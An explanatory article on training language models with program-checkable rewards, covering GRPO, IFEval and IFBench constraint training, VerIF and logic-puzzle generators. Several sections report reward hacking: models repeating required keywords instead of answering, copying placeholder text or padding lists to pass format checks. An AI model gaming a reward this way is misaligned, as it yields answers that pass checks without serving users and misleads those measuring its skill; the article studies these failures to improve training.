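# Training open-ended skills through synthetic tasks that a program can check

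## What does it mean to train an open-ended skill through checkable tasks?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, each answer receives a score (the reward), and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method works best where a program can compute the score exactly, as it can when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a piece of code has tests to pass. Much of what people ask of a language model has no such test. For example, nobody can write a short program that separates a good summary from a mediocre one. Developers have therefore built exercises that resemble some part of the open-ended skill and that a program can check exactly, and they train models on these exercises in the hope that the skill itself improves.

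### One request, and the part of it a program can check

Suppose a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in at most 150 words that mentions mascarpone exactly twice. A few lines of Python can check both requirements by splitting the answer at its spaces to count the words, then counting the occurrences of "mascarpone". Neither check measures whether the recipe is good. A recipe whose cream never sets could pass both, and so would the text "mascarpone mascarpone", which isn't a recipe.

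The *target skill* is the ability the developer wants, which here is writing a useful answer that respects everything in the request. A *proxy task* is the exercise that stands in for that skill during training, which here is meeting the word limit and the mention count. A *verifier* is the program that scores an answer by fixed rules. Researchers call its scores "rule-based" or "verifiable" rewards, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, treats the two names as equivalent.

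Two kinds of model can try to score what the verifier leaves out. A *reward model* is a neural network trained on preferences, typically people's choices between two answers, and it gives a whole answer a single number. A *judge model* is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to rate or compare answers, and researchers use it mostly for evaluation. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score how well an answer served the user's request after the countable constraint had been removed from the request. Either kind of model could roughly tell a decent tiramisu recipe from a bad one, but either can also be wrong in ways that nobody has written down.

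### From scores to a changed model

Training on a verifier's scores is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues introduced the term in November 2024 in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of openly documented models. They kept the usual set-up for learning from human preferences but replaced the reward model with a verification function. A correct answer scored 10 points and any other answer scored 0, and a penalty was subtracted for drifting too far from the model's starting point. They acknowledged that earlier work had done the same for mathematics alone. Their own mixture of about 30,000 prompts combined two sets of mathematics problems with prompts that set countable constraints.

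The other ingredient, group scoring, came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question. In that first version, a learned reward model still produced the scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) combined group scoring with fixed rules on a large scale. During training, the variant that used only rule-based rewards improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam.

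Group scoring goes as follows. The model writes several answers to one prompt (16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, eight in the example here). The verifier scores each of them. From each score the algorithm subtracts the group's average, and it divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows an invented group for the tiramisu request. An answer that meets both conditions gets a reward of 1, and any other answer gets 0.

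| Answer | Words | "Mascarpone" | What a cook would find | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 2 | sound recipe | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 188 | 2 | sound recipe | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 131 | 1 | sound recipe | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 61 | 2 | no coffee, no quantities | 1 | +1.73 |
| 5 | 163 | 3 | sound recipe | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 97 | 0 | a cheesecake | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 210 | 4 | rambling | 0 | −0.58 |
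| 8 | 155 | 2 | the best of the eight | 0 | −0.58 |

Two of the eight answers pass, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failing answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in answers 1 and 4, and lowers the probability of every token in the others. A clipping rule limits how far one update can usefully change any token's probability. The whole answer shares one advantage, so the algorithm can't credit the particular sentence that made it pass. Answer 4 gets the same advantage as answer 1 even though no one could cook from it, and the best recipe of the eight becomes less likely because it is five words too long. Over thousands of prompts these accidents should average out and training should reinforce whatever tends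 to go with passing, so good recipes become more likely only if they pass more often than bad ones.

Rarity matters as well. Had six answers passed, each pass would have earned only 0.58 and each failure would have cost 1.73.

If all eight answers pass, the mean is 1, every score equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. (Strictly, it is zero divided by zero, which software avoids by adding a tiny constant to the denominator.) The advantages are also zero if all eight fail. In both cases, the reward makes no token more or less likely, and the computing time spent on the eight answers is wasted. *DSPO* (2025), which applies the method to models that use search tools, describes both cases this way. Such groups are common. For example, a model that passes a given task 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times in three. Partial credit helps somewhat. Pyatkin and colleagues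 add up a separate reward for each constraint, so answer 2, which meets one condition, would beat answer 7, which meets neither, even in a group where no answer met both. The problem is also specific to group scoring. Lambert and colleagues used an older algorithm, PPO, in which a second network predicts the expected score, so eight passes can still change the model if the prediction was lower.

A common remedy is to discard the uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps sampling until the training batch holds only mixed groups. Adding this step to the recipe raised the AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any change the paper lists. But the sampling can require many answers. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the expected number needed to get both a pass and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the chance of passing. That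 is 3 answers at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter also narrows training to problems of medium difficulty, because hard ones rarely produce a mixed group.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds a subtler problem. On a hard prompt, the discarded groups contain only wrong answers, so the filter magnifies the average penalty on a wrong answer while hardly changing the average reward for a right one. The model learns to avoid the errors it has made more than to repeat its rare successes. On any of these accounts, whether a proxy task can teach anything depends on the current model as much as on the task, and a useful task may become too easy as the model improves.

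### Measuring the result

The simplest measure of success is the chance that a single answer is correct. A more lenient measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers usually draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the n include at least one correct answer. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They then average over problems. For the tiramisu group, with n = 8 and c = 2, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. The shortcut 1 − 0.75⁴ gives only 0.68, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

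The measure is useful because one number can rise while the other does not. *DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model's most frequent answer but left pass@k unchanged. This suggests that training made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, but added few new ones. The result comes from one 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, and the model's developers suspected that their narrow choice of questions and plain sampling method were partly responsible.

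Neither measure is evidence about the target skill unless someone applies it to tasks beyond the training set. *Transfer* is improvement on kinds of tasks that training did not include, and a *held-out* task is one that the developer kept out of training to test for it. Transfer can be narrow or broad. A model that has practised word limits might get better at another countable condition, such as ending every sentence with a question mark. It might also write better recipes, which would be much broader transfer and is what matters to the user.

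### Why developers prefer a verifier, and what they give up

A reward model would score the recipe as well as the word count, but over a long training run the model being trained finds answers that the reward model overrates. This problem, called *reward hacking*, is the main reason to prefer verifiers. *DeepSeek-R1* cites it, along with the resources needed to keep retraining a reward model, as a reason for using no neural reward model on reasoning tasks. DeepSeek did use scores based on another DeepSeek model's preferences to train general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer exposure could lead to hacking. Lambert and colleagues got noisier results when they added a reward model's scores to the verifier's than when they used the verifier alone, though Pyatkin and colleagues later found a use for such a mixture.

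The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) correctly describes rule-based checking as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", but an answer can satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. No answer can make a word counter miscount, yet "mascarpone mascarpone" gets full marks. A verifier can be flawless even when the task it scores is a poor proxy for the skill. When training keeps raising the proxy score while the target skill stalls or gets worse, this is called *over-optimisation*, and both groups that trained on countable constraints ran into it.

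Developers also have to leave out a good deal of subject matter. Even in mathematics, they may have to change problems so that a program can check the answers. The *DAPO* team had a language model rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer was (a + √b)/c, the new problem asked for a + b + c. This doesn't work for proofs, which have no whole number to extract. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to construct, and calls scaling pure reinforcement learning to such tasks an open challenge.

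### Four kinds of proxy task

Of these tasks, those with countable constraints are closest to the skill they are meant to train, which is following instructions. The developer takes an ordinary request, adds conditions that a short function can check, and rewards answers that meet them. Lambert and colleagues drew their conditions from IFEval, a benchmark with 25 templates such as length limits and required keywords. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more for training and a separate 58 for testing. This approach assumes that meeting stated conditions is part of following instructions, which is hard to dispute, because a user who asks for 150 words and gets 300 hasn't got what they asked for. It also assumes that practice on checkable conditions carries over to the rest, which is an empirical question. Pyatkin and colleagues concede that many of the conditions real users set have no easy check.

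Logic puzzles do not resemble the tasks users need done. On an island where each person always lies or always tells the truth, A says that B is a liar, and B says that both of them are truthful. Only one assignment fits (A is truthful, B lies), and a program can confirm it by trying all four. The argument for training on such puzzles is that the solver must suppose something, follow the consequences and drop the supposition if it leads to a contradiction, as someone does when debugging a program or reading a contract. The training can improve those other tasks only if the model uses the same internal operations for them as for the puzzles. Otherwise, it learns only a method for solving this kind of puzzle.

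Training on generated environments relies on the same assumption and tries to make it more likely to hold by using many kinds of problem. An *environment* is a problem generator together with its verifier and, usually, a difficulty setting. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) collects more than 100 of them, including algebra, graph problems, geometry and games. A setting such as the number of nodes in a graph or the length of a word makes the problems harder as the model improves, which also helps with the uniform groups described earlier. Fresh problems prevent the model from memorising answers, but it can still memorise a procedure that fits one generator. The hope is that, with enough different generators, learning general methods works better than learning a separate trick for each.

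When a model proposes its own tasks, no person has to write them. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model is both *proposer* and *solver*. The proposer might write a short program and an input. Python runs the program to get the true output, which the solver must predict without running any code. The proposer gets no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right, because a group of attempts that all score the same gives no training signal. The method assumes that the model can find what it needs to practise. Python guarantees that the answer to each task is correct, and the proposer's reward favours tasks that the solver sometimes fails, but neither affects whether the tasks lead towards a skill that someone wants.

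## Does training on checkable constraints teach a model to follow instructions?

Researchers used countable constraints to test models before anyone used them for training. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with 25 types of instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". The researchers chose checkable instructions because human ratings were slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and a language model doing the rating might be biased or not good enough. The same kind of check can also provide rewards for training, and a year later Lambert and colleagues were training on the same templates.

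### Building a training prompt

Each constraint starts as a template with blanks. IFTrain is the set of 29 training constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues published in July 2025. One of its templates requires the m-th word of the answer's n-th sentence to be a given keyword, where the keyword, m and n are the blanks. Checking this takes about ten lines of Python. The version below is an illustration, not the code they released.

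```python
import re

def check(answer, keyword, n, m):
    sentences = re.split(r"(?<=[.!?])\s+", answer.strip())
    if len(sentences) < n:
        return 0
    words = sentences[n - 1].split()
    if len(words) < m:
        return 0
    word = words[m - 1].strip(".,;:!?*()\"'")
    return int(word.lower() == keyword.lower())
```

The function splits the answer wherever a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark comes before a space, then compares the m-th word of the n-th piece with the keyword. If the keyword is "mascarpone", n = 2 and m = 4, the answer "Whisk four egg yolks with the sugar. Fold in the mascarpone until no streaks remain." scores 1. If the first sentence ends "with approx. 100 g of sugar" instead, the answer scores 0, because the function treats "approx." as the end of a sentence and "100 g of sugar" as the second sentence. A reader would count two sentences in both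 versions. Training then rewards the model for following the function's definition of a sentence, and a model that loses reward this way often enough will stop using abbreviations.

The developer fills the blanks with random values and appends the result to an ordinary request. Pyatkin and colleagues drew their requests from the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3 and appended up to six constraints to each, taken from IFTrain and IFEval. Some constraints contradict each other, such as a ban on repeating any word and a requirement that one word appear five times. A table of such conflicts keeps the generator from combining them. Most of their experiments used between 60,000 and 100,000 prompts built this way.

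These prompts take little work to produce because nobody has to write a reference answer for them. But the constraint often has nothing to do with the request. In one prompt from the paper, the request is to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and the constraint is that the answer must be at least 972 words long.

With several constraints on one prompt, the developer must also decide what a partly compliant answer is worth. The reward in this case is a sum:

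reward = Σᵢ (checkᵢ × multiplierᵢ × weightᵢ)

Here checkᵢ is the verifier's result for the i-th constraint, and the other two factors let the developer weight some constraints more heavily. Rewarding only answers that meet every constraint is stricter, but it produces many of the all-failing groups described earlier. For example, a model that meets each of five constraints half the time, independently, meets all five in one answer out of 32.

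Partial credit has its own weakness, which *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) calls reward ambiguity. In the tiramisu group from the previous section, answer 2 breaks the word limit and answer 3 breaks the mention count. Each meets one of the two conditions and gets the same reward, so the score doesn't show which condition each missed.

Zhang and colleagues address this by taking some of the failed answers and deleting the broken conditions from the request. Answer 2, a 188-word recipe that mentions mascarpone twice, fully satisfies the request once the word limit is deleted. The model trains on the answer with both requests, receiving a reward of 1 for the shortened request and 0 for the original. The requests differ only in the word limit, so the model has to notice it. The researchers report better scores than earlier methods, with less computation.

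### New constraints

By 2025 IFEval no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many leading models scored above 80%, some with only 2 billion parameters. They suspected that the models had become good at those 25 templates in particular. To test this, they built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints on 300 prompts. The requests come from an unreleased part of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and annotators checked that each constraint made sense for its request. Some constraints are very demanding, such as including ten palindromes of at least five characters or using only words whose length is a prime number. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

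They conclude that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap between the two scores doesn't establish this by itself, because the new constraints are also harder. A model trained on neither benchmark would presumably still fail more often at including ten palindromes than at mentioning a keyword three times.

Another of their experiments is better evidence. They trained models on familiar templates but filled the blanks with values from outside the test range. For example, a limit on the number of sentences might be between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. These models consistently did worse on IFEval than models whose training range covered the test values, so part of what a model learns from a template is tied to the numbers it practised with. A wider range that included the test values worked as well as the exact test range, and often better.

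The main result is for Tülu-3-8B-DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on preference pairs but not yet with a verifier. RLVR on constraints raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a score near 45% has a standard error of about three points, and the gain is far too large to be luck. Constraints about individual words improved most, from 7.0 to 48.1, while counting constraints improved much less, from 45.3 to 53.1.

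It is harder to tell how far this skill transferred, because some of the "unseen" test constraints closely resemble training constraints. The keyword-position template above also appears in IFBench, almost word for word. IFTrain bans repeating any word, and IFBench limits how often any word may appear. Both also include a task of copying a span of text, identified by character position in IFTrain and by word position in IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues do not report separate results for test constraints that have no close match in training.

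### What helps on unseen constraints

Putting several constraints on one training prompt helps. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts have at most two.

The evidence for using more templates is weaker. When the developers added IFEval's templates to IFTrain five at a time, IFEval scores were highest with all 25 included, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number. They still recommend variety. They also left out one category of constraint at a time, and found that removing length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores most, while removing letter case or format constraints barely mattered. The model had already scored 94.2% on format before any of this training, against 68.6% on length, so it had little left to learn about format, and the result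 is not good evidence that practice on length teaches format.

Verifiers can also supply data for training without reinforcement learning. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model trains on fixed pairs of answers and learns to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Pyatkin and colleagues sampled answers from five models and paired those that met every constraint with those that broke at least one. They then trained with either DPO or GRPO, the group-scoring method, on the same 31,751 prompts.

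| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | DPO | 76.89 | 25.2 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | 85.77 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning and DPO | DPO | 79.67 | 29.3 |
| Tülu 3 after fine-tuning and DPO | GRPO | 89.65 | 30.6 |

GRPO scores higher in every comparison. Its lead is nine or ten points on IFEval but only 3.4 and 1.3 on IFBench, where a score near 30% on 300 prompts has a standard error of 2.6 points. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning does better on unseen constraints. Training the same DPO model with the full recipe raised its IFBench score to 44.6, 14 points above the GRPO run in the table. The algorithm was the same, so the difference must come from the data or the length of training.

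Each preference pair needs an answer that meets all the constraints, and even the best of the five models produced one for only 26% of the prompts. Of these fully correct answers, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five, so the pairs contain few hard combinations. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *IFDECORATOR*. They sampled 64 answers to each instruction, but only a fifth of the instructions gave a usable pair, and DPO barely changed the model's IFEval score, from 72.6 to 71.5. Their reinforcement learning raised it to 83.7.

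Better-chosen pairs can close part of the gap. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changes one constraint in a request so that some answers suit only one version. If the word limit for a recipe rises from 150 to 200, for example, a 180-word recipe satisfies only the new request. To learn from such pairs, the model has to attend to the number in the request, much as in the replay method described earlier.

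DPO on 12,000 of these pairs, built from IFBench's training data, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFBench score from 26.5 to 34.9 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 22.5 to 34.4. DPO on ordinary pairs of passing and failing answers slightly lowered the Qwen model's score, to 24.8. Both gains are at least as large as the gain from GRPO in the table, but the comparison is rough because the models differ.

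It is also unclear whether this training adds a new ability or makes an existing one more reliable. In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k on IFEval before training and found that pass@64 was more than 20% higher than pass@1. So, at least for constraints as easy as IFEval's, training may mostly make compliant answers more frequent, as *DeepSeekMath* suggested for mathematics. Peng and colleagues do not report this measurement for IFBench's harder constraints.

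### What the answers lose

A model can meet more of IFBench's constraints than a leading assistant and still be almost useless as an assistant. Pyatkin and colleagues applied constraint training directly to base models, which had only learned to continue text, and prompted them to reason before answering. These models ended up with higher IFBench scores than models that had been trained as assistants first. The Llama 3.1 base model reached 54.1 and the Qwen2.5 base model 53.7, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50. But the Qwen model scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model. The developers reasonably attribute the low score to the lack of general training.

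Tülu-3-8B-DPO is the more important case, because it was already a competent assistant. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, which tests everyday requests, fell by more than a third, from 33.5 to 21.3, while its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning moved by at most 2.3 points. The developers write that the training "slightly harms" some other evaluations, but the drop on AlpacaEval 2 is a substantial loss for users.

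When GPT-4.1 rated answers without being shown the constraints, it also gave higher ratings to those the model wrote before constraint training, on both IFEval and IFBench. This comparison is harder to interpret. If a user asks for a summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet, even the best possible answer will be a poor summary, and a rater who hasn't seen the constraint will score it below one that ignores the constraint. The fall on AlpacaEval 2 can't be explained this way, because its requests had no added constraints.

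In one extreme case, the model responded to the flower-shop prompt by writing only the five required keywords, in bold, over and over. The prompt required the word "interview" at least five times, four other keywords, six highlighted passages and the 972 words. The answer to the problem, a cut of 19.6 yuan, takes a few lines of algebra. But the verifier doesn't reward the answer, and each additional word about flowers could break a constraint.

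### Adding a reward model

The remedy that Pyatkin and colleagues tried was to let a reward model score the whole answer as well. Let V be the verifier's reward, S the reward model's score and α a threshold. The combined reward F is:

- F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > α
- F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ α
- F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold α is 7, roughly the average score the reward model gives. An answer that meets at least one constraint gains a point if the reward model scores it above α and loses half a point otherwise. If it meets none, it gets nothing extra, however high its score.

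The table applies this to the tiramisu group, assuming that each condition is worth one point and that the reward model recognises a sound recipe.

| Answer | Conditions met | Sound recipe? | Reward, verifier alone | Advantage | Combined reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both | yes | 2 | +1.41 | 3 | +1.59 |
| 2 | mentions | yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.61 |
| 3 | words | yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.61 |
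| 4 | both | no | 2 | +1.41 | 1.5 | +0.12 |
| 5 | neither | yes | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 6 | words | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.86 |
| 7 | neither | no | 0 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 8 | mentions | yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | +0.61 |

When the reward comes from the verifier alone, the recipe without coffee or quantities (answer 4) ties for first place, and the cheesecake (answer 6) gets the same reward as the best of the eight recipes (answer 8). The combined reward corrects both faults, but it also ranks answer 4, which meets every constraint, below three recipes that don't. Many cooks would agree with that ranking, but it gives the model less incentive to meet every constraint.

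After 1,100 steps with the combined reward, Tülu-3-8B-DPO scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to its original 33.5. Its IFEval score was 86.1, five points above where it started. On IFBench, which tests new constraints, it scored only 30, a gain of fewer than five points, compared with 19 from training on the verifier alone. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the mixed model as slightly weaker at following constraints, which is fair for IFEval but understates the loss on IFBench. They tried only one threshold and one pair of bonuses, so a different setting might lose less, and they didn't test whether the lenient treatment of partial failures caused the loss.

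### Letting a language model check the rest

VerIF, a method from Peng and colleagues, checks an answer against the user's stated constraints, including those a program can't check, rather than scoring its overall quality as a reward model does. Code checks the constraints on length, format and keywords. QwQ-32B, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict, checks the rest, such as those on style and content. Each of the two returns 1 if the answer meets all the constraints assigned to it and 0 otherwise, and the reward is their average.

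They based this division of labour on a trial with pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair broke a constraint. When the broken constraint was countable, code picked the better answer 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. When it concerned style or content, the figures were 13.2% for code and 48.1% for QwQ. Scores can fall below half presumably because a checker that passes both answers has picked neither. Using code for countable constraints and QwQ for style and content gave 58.1% overall, against 48.6% for code alone and 37.4% for QwQ alone.

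Their training prompts are also less arbitrary than random combinations of constraints. The researchers started from existing answers and had a language model write down constraints that each answer already satisfied, so nearly every set of constraints can be met and most suit the request. The dataset has 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints needed QwQ to check them.

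The next table shows how Tülu 3 performed when it was trained with different parts of the method after supervised fine-tuning. Multi-IF tests constraints over several conversation turns and languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
| VerIF (code and QwQ) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
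| QwQ checks all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| QwQ checks style and content; countable constraints earn nothing | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Code checks countable constraints; the rest earn nothing | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Code and Qwen2.5-72B in place of QwQ | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |

IFEval contains only countable constraints, but training that rewarded only uncountable ones improved scores on it by about eight points, slightly more than training that rewarded only countable ones. Practice with one kind of constraint evidently helps with the other. The reverse doesn't seem to work as well, since the model trained by code alone ended up below its starting score on CFBench. That run had less to learn from, because fewer than a quarter of the constraints were countable, and these are single runs in which a few points could be chance. Still, this result is the most direct evidence here on the section's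 question, and it suggests that training on countable constraints alone is a poor substitute for training on the conditions people set.

VerIF also didn't lower answer quality much, if at all. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while a small version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 16.6 to 15.5. But the Tülu model had never trained on preferences and started very low. The finished Tülu 3 scored 39.9 in the same evaluation. Nobody has shown that VerIF would have prevented a drop in Tülu-3-8B-DPO, which started with a higher score.

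Using a language model as a judge brings back two difficulties that verifiers had removed, one of which is the computation it needs. With eight GPUs serving QwQ, computing the rewards took about 180 seconds per batch, or 80% of each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on QwQ's verdicts to replace it. The replacement needs only one GPU, but training with it gave an IFEval score of 80.0, compared with 84.5 with QwQ.

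The other difficulty is that style and content have no exact standard, even for people. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models check constraints, reports that people reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92 at recognising constraints that an answer had followed, but only 0.74 at recognising violations. A language model that learned to check as people do would still miss many violations.

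### Checking the user's intent

The flower-shop answer failed because no check covered the request itself. Guo and colleagues add one called IntentCheck, in which a language model works out what the user wanted, ignoring the surface constraints, and judges whether the answer delivers it. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it passes IntentCheck and every constraint, and 0 otherwise. In the tiramisu group, only answer 1 would earn a reward. Unlike the combined reward above, this rule never rewards a good recipe that breaks the word limit. Because the rule makes successes rarer, the method keeps only instructions that a model passes some of the time. Without this filter, IFEval fell from 83.7 to 79.1.

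They also built a test for cheating, which is not used in the reward. It consists of trap instructions, such as a request for a blog title in double angle brackets, written as `<<title>>`. A model that copies `<<title>>` passes the format check without writing a title. The test uses fixed rules to detect this and three similar tricks: empty list items, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The hack rate is the share of trap instructions for which the answer contains at least one of these four tricks.

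With IntentCheck, the hack rate fell from 14.5% to 7.6%. When only scripts supplied the reward, it peaked at 65.7% during training. A penalty for drifting from the original model, which developers often use to prevent reward hacking, didn't keep the rate down. The version without IntentCheck hacked the reward more often but scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0% compared with 87.4% for the best complete system.

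The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on FollowBench, from 52.0 to 56.1. FollowBench includes open-ended constraints and uses a judge model to grade them. The model's average over 12 general benchmarks stayed almost level, at 67.2, when a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did the checking, but fell to 64.7 when the checker was the same size as the model being trained.

The traps only catch tricks that someone has thought of, so a low hack rate can't rule out others. Guo and colleagues also don't report IFBench scores, so it's unclear whether IntentCheck avoids the large drop on new constraints that came with the reward model.

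### Constraint scores and satisfied users

There is only indirect evidence on whether a high score on IFEval or IFBench predicts that users will be satisfied. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, scored a "model" that answers every prompt with "AAA". It got 17.55 on IFEval, close to the 19.72 of GPT-2, an early language model. Some constraints, such as an upper limit on length, are easy to meet by writing almost nothing. This mainly shows that low scores mean little, since no useful assistant scores anywhere near 17. The 90.0% in the previous section showed a different problem with high scores.

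The wording of the prompts matters too. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) adds nine close variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts and a score, reliable@10, that covers all ten versions. Zhou and Shbita cite a fall of up to 61.8% from this work as a sign that IFEval measures sensitivity to surface form. That may be too strong. If the score requires success on all ten versions, as its name suggests, a model that passed each version 90% of the time, independently, would pass all ten only 35% of the time. That is a 61% fall from 90%, even though the model is no worse at the new wordings. The reported fall could therefore come from general inconsistency, which is a problem for users but a different one from having memorised the test.

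Other results suggest that meeting constraints and writing good answers are partly separate abilities. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares ways of choosing a small, high-quality subset of examples for fine-tuning. The chosen subsets improved scores on knowledge and answer quality but not on IFEval, where training on all the data did best. Pyatkin and colleagues compared constraint accuracy with GPT-4.1's ratings for several existing models. The two tended to rise together for Tülu-3-70B, but for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct one tended to fall as the other rose. A constraint score therefore can't replace a quality rating unless we know how the two are related for that model.

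Leading models have improved a lot on IFBench since its release. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a running comparison by an independent testing company, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. In May 2026 Ai2, the institute that developed IFBench, compared these scores with the company's broader index of capability and found that the rankings didn't match. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 all scored 57 on the index, but on IFBench the Gemini model scored 77.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 73.9%, and the leading Claude models, including Opus 4.7, scored between 54.3% and 58.6%.

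Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training on code and tool use, where developers invest most, rarely improves precise instruction following as a by-product. If he is right, the differences between models may largely reflect which developers chose to train on such constraints. IFBench's 58 templates have also been public since July 2025, so developers can now train models on them directly, as some did with the 25 in IFEval.

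## Does practice on logic puzzles improve reasoning elsewhere?

Few users need a language model to solve logic puzzles about who is lying, whereas they might ask for a word limit. Training on such puzzles is therefore worth the computation only if the model gets better at something else. Most researchers have looked for that improvement in competition mathematics, where a program can also check the answers.

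### Making and checking a puzzle

Researchers call the island puzzles knights and knaves, after the truth-tellers and the liars. The generator chooses the answer first, then gives each person a statement that fits it. For example, if Ana and Cleo are knaves and Ben is a knight, it gives Ana and Cleo false statements and Ben a true one. Ana says that Ben is a knave, Ben says that Ana and Cleo are of the same kind, and Cleo says that all three are knights.

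This draft is faulty because its statements also fit an island where Ana is a knight and the other two are knaves. A program can discover this by trying all eight combinations. If it changes Cleo's statement to "Ana is a knight", only the intended solution remains. *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) requires a unique solution for all seven types of puzzle it generates, so that the reward is never ambiguous.

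A solver might first suppose that Ana is a knight. Ben is then a knave, so his statement is false, and Ana and Cleo must differ, which makes Cleo a knave. But Cleo says that Ana is a knight, which would be true, and knaves don't tell the truth. So Ana must be a knave, which makes Ben a knight and Cleo a knave. The verifier compares the three identities in the final answer with the three the generator chose, which requires none of this reasoning, and gives a reward only if all of them match. A random guess succeeds one time in eight here, and one time in 128 with seven islanders.

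Checking a Sudoku solution is far easier than finding one. To check a completed grid, a program confirms that the clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once, which requires reading fewer than 300 cells. A puzzle with 30 clues leaves 51 cells empty, and there are 9⁵¹ ways to fill them, or about 5 × 10⁴⁸. A solver doesn't need to try them all, because each digit rules out others. But on a hard puzzle, it may still have to guess, follow the consequences and go back when a row ends up with two sevens. A conventional program does this in a fraction of a second on a 9 × 9 grid, but a language model has to carry out the search in writing.

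A program can therefore check answers correctly and with little compute even for puzzles that no available model can solve. Competition mathematics lacks this advantage because its verifier compares the answer with a reference answer that somebody had to work out. Puzzles must still be easy enough for the model to learn from. In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) wrote generators or collected data for 35 puzzle-like tasks, and capped the difficulty at the level where DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's o3-mini could solve a puzzle at least once in ten attempts. A 7-billion-parameter model scored zero on eight of the tasks even with easier versions, so they removed those tasks from its training set.

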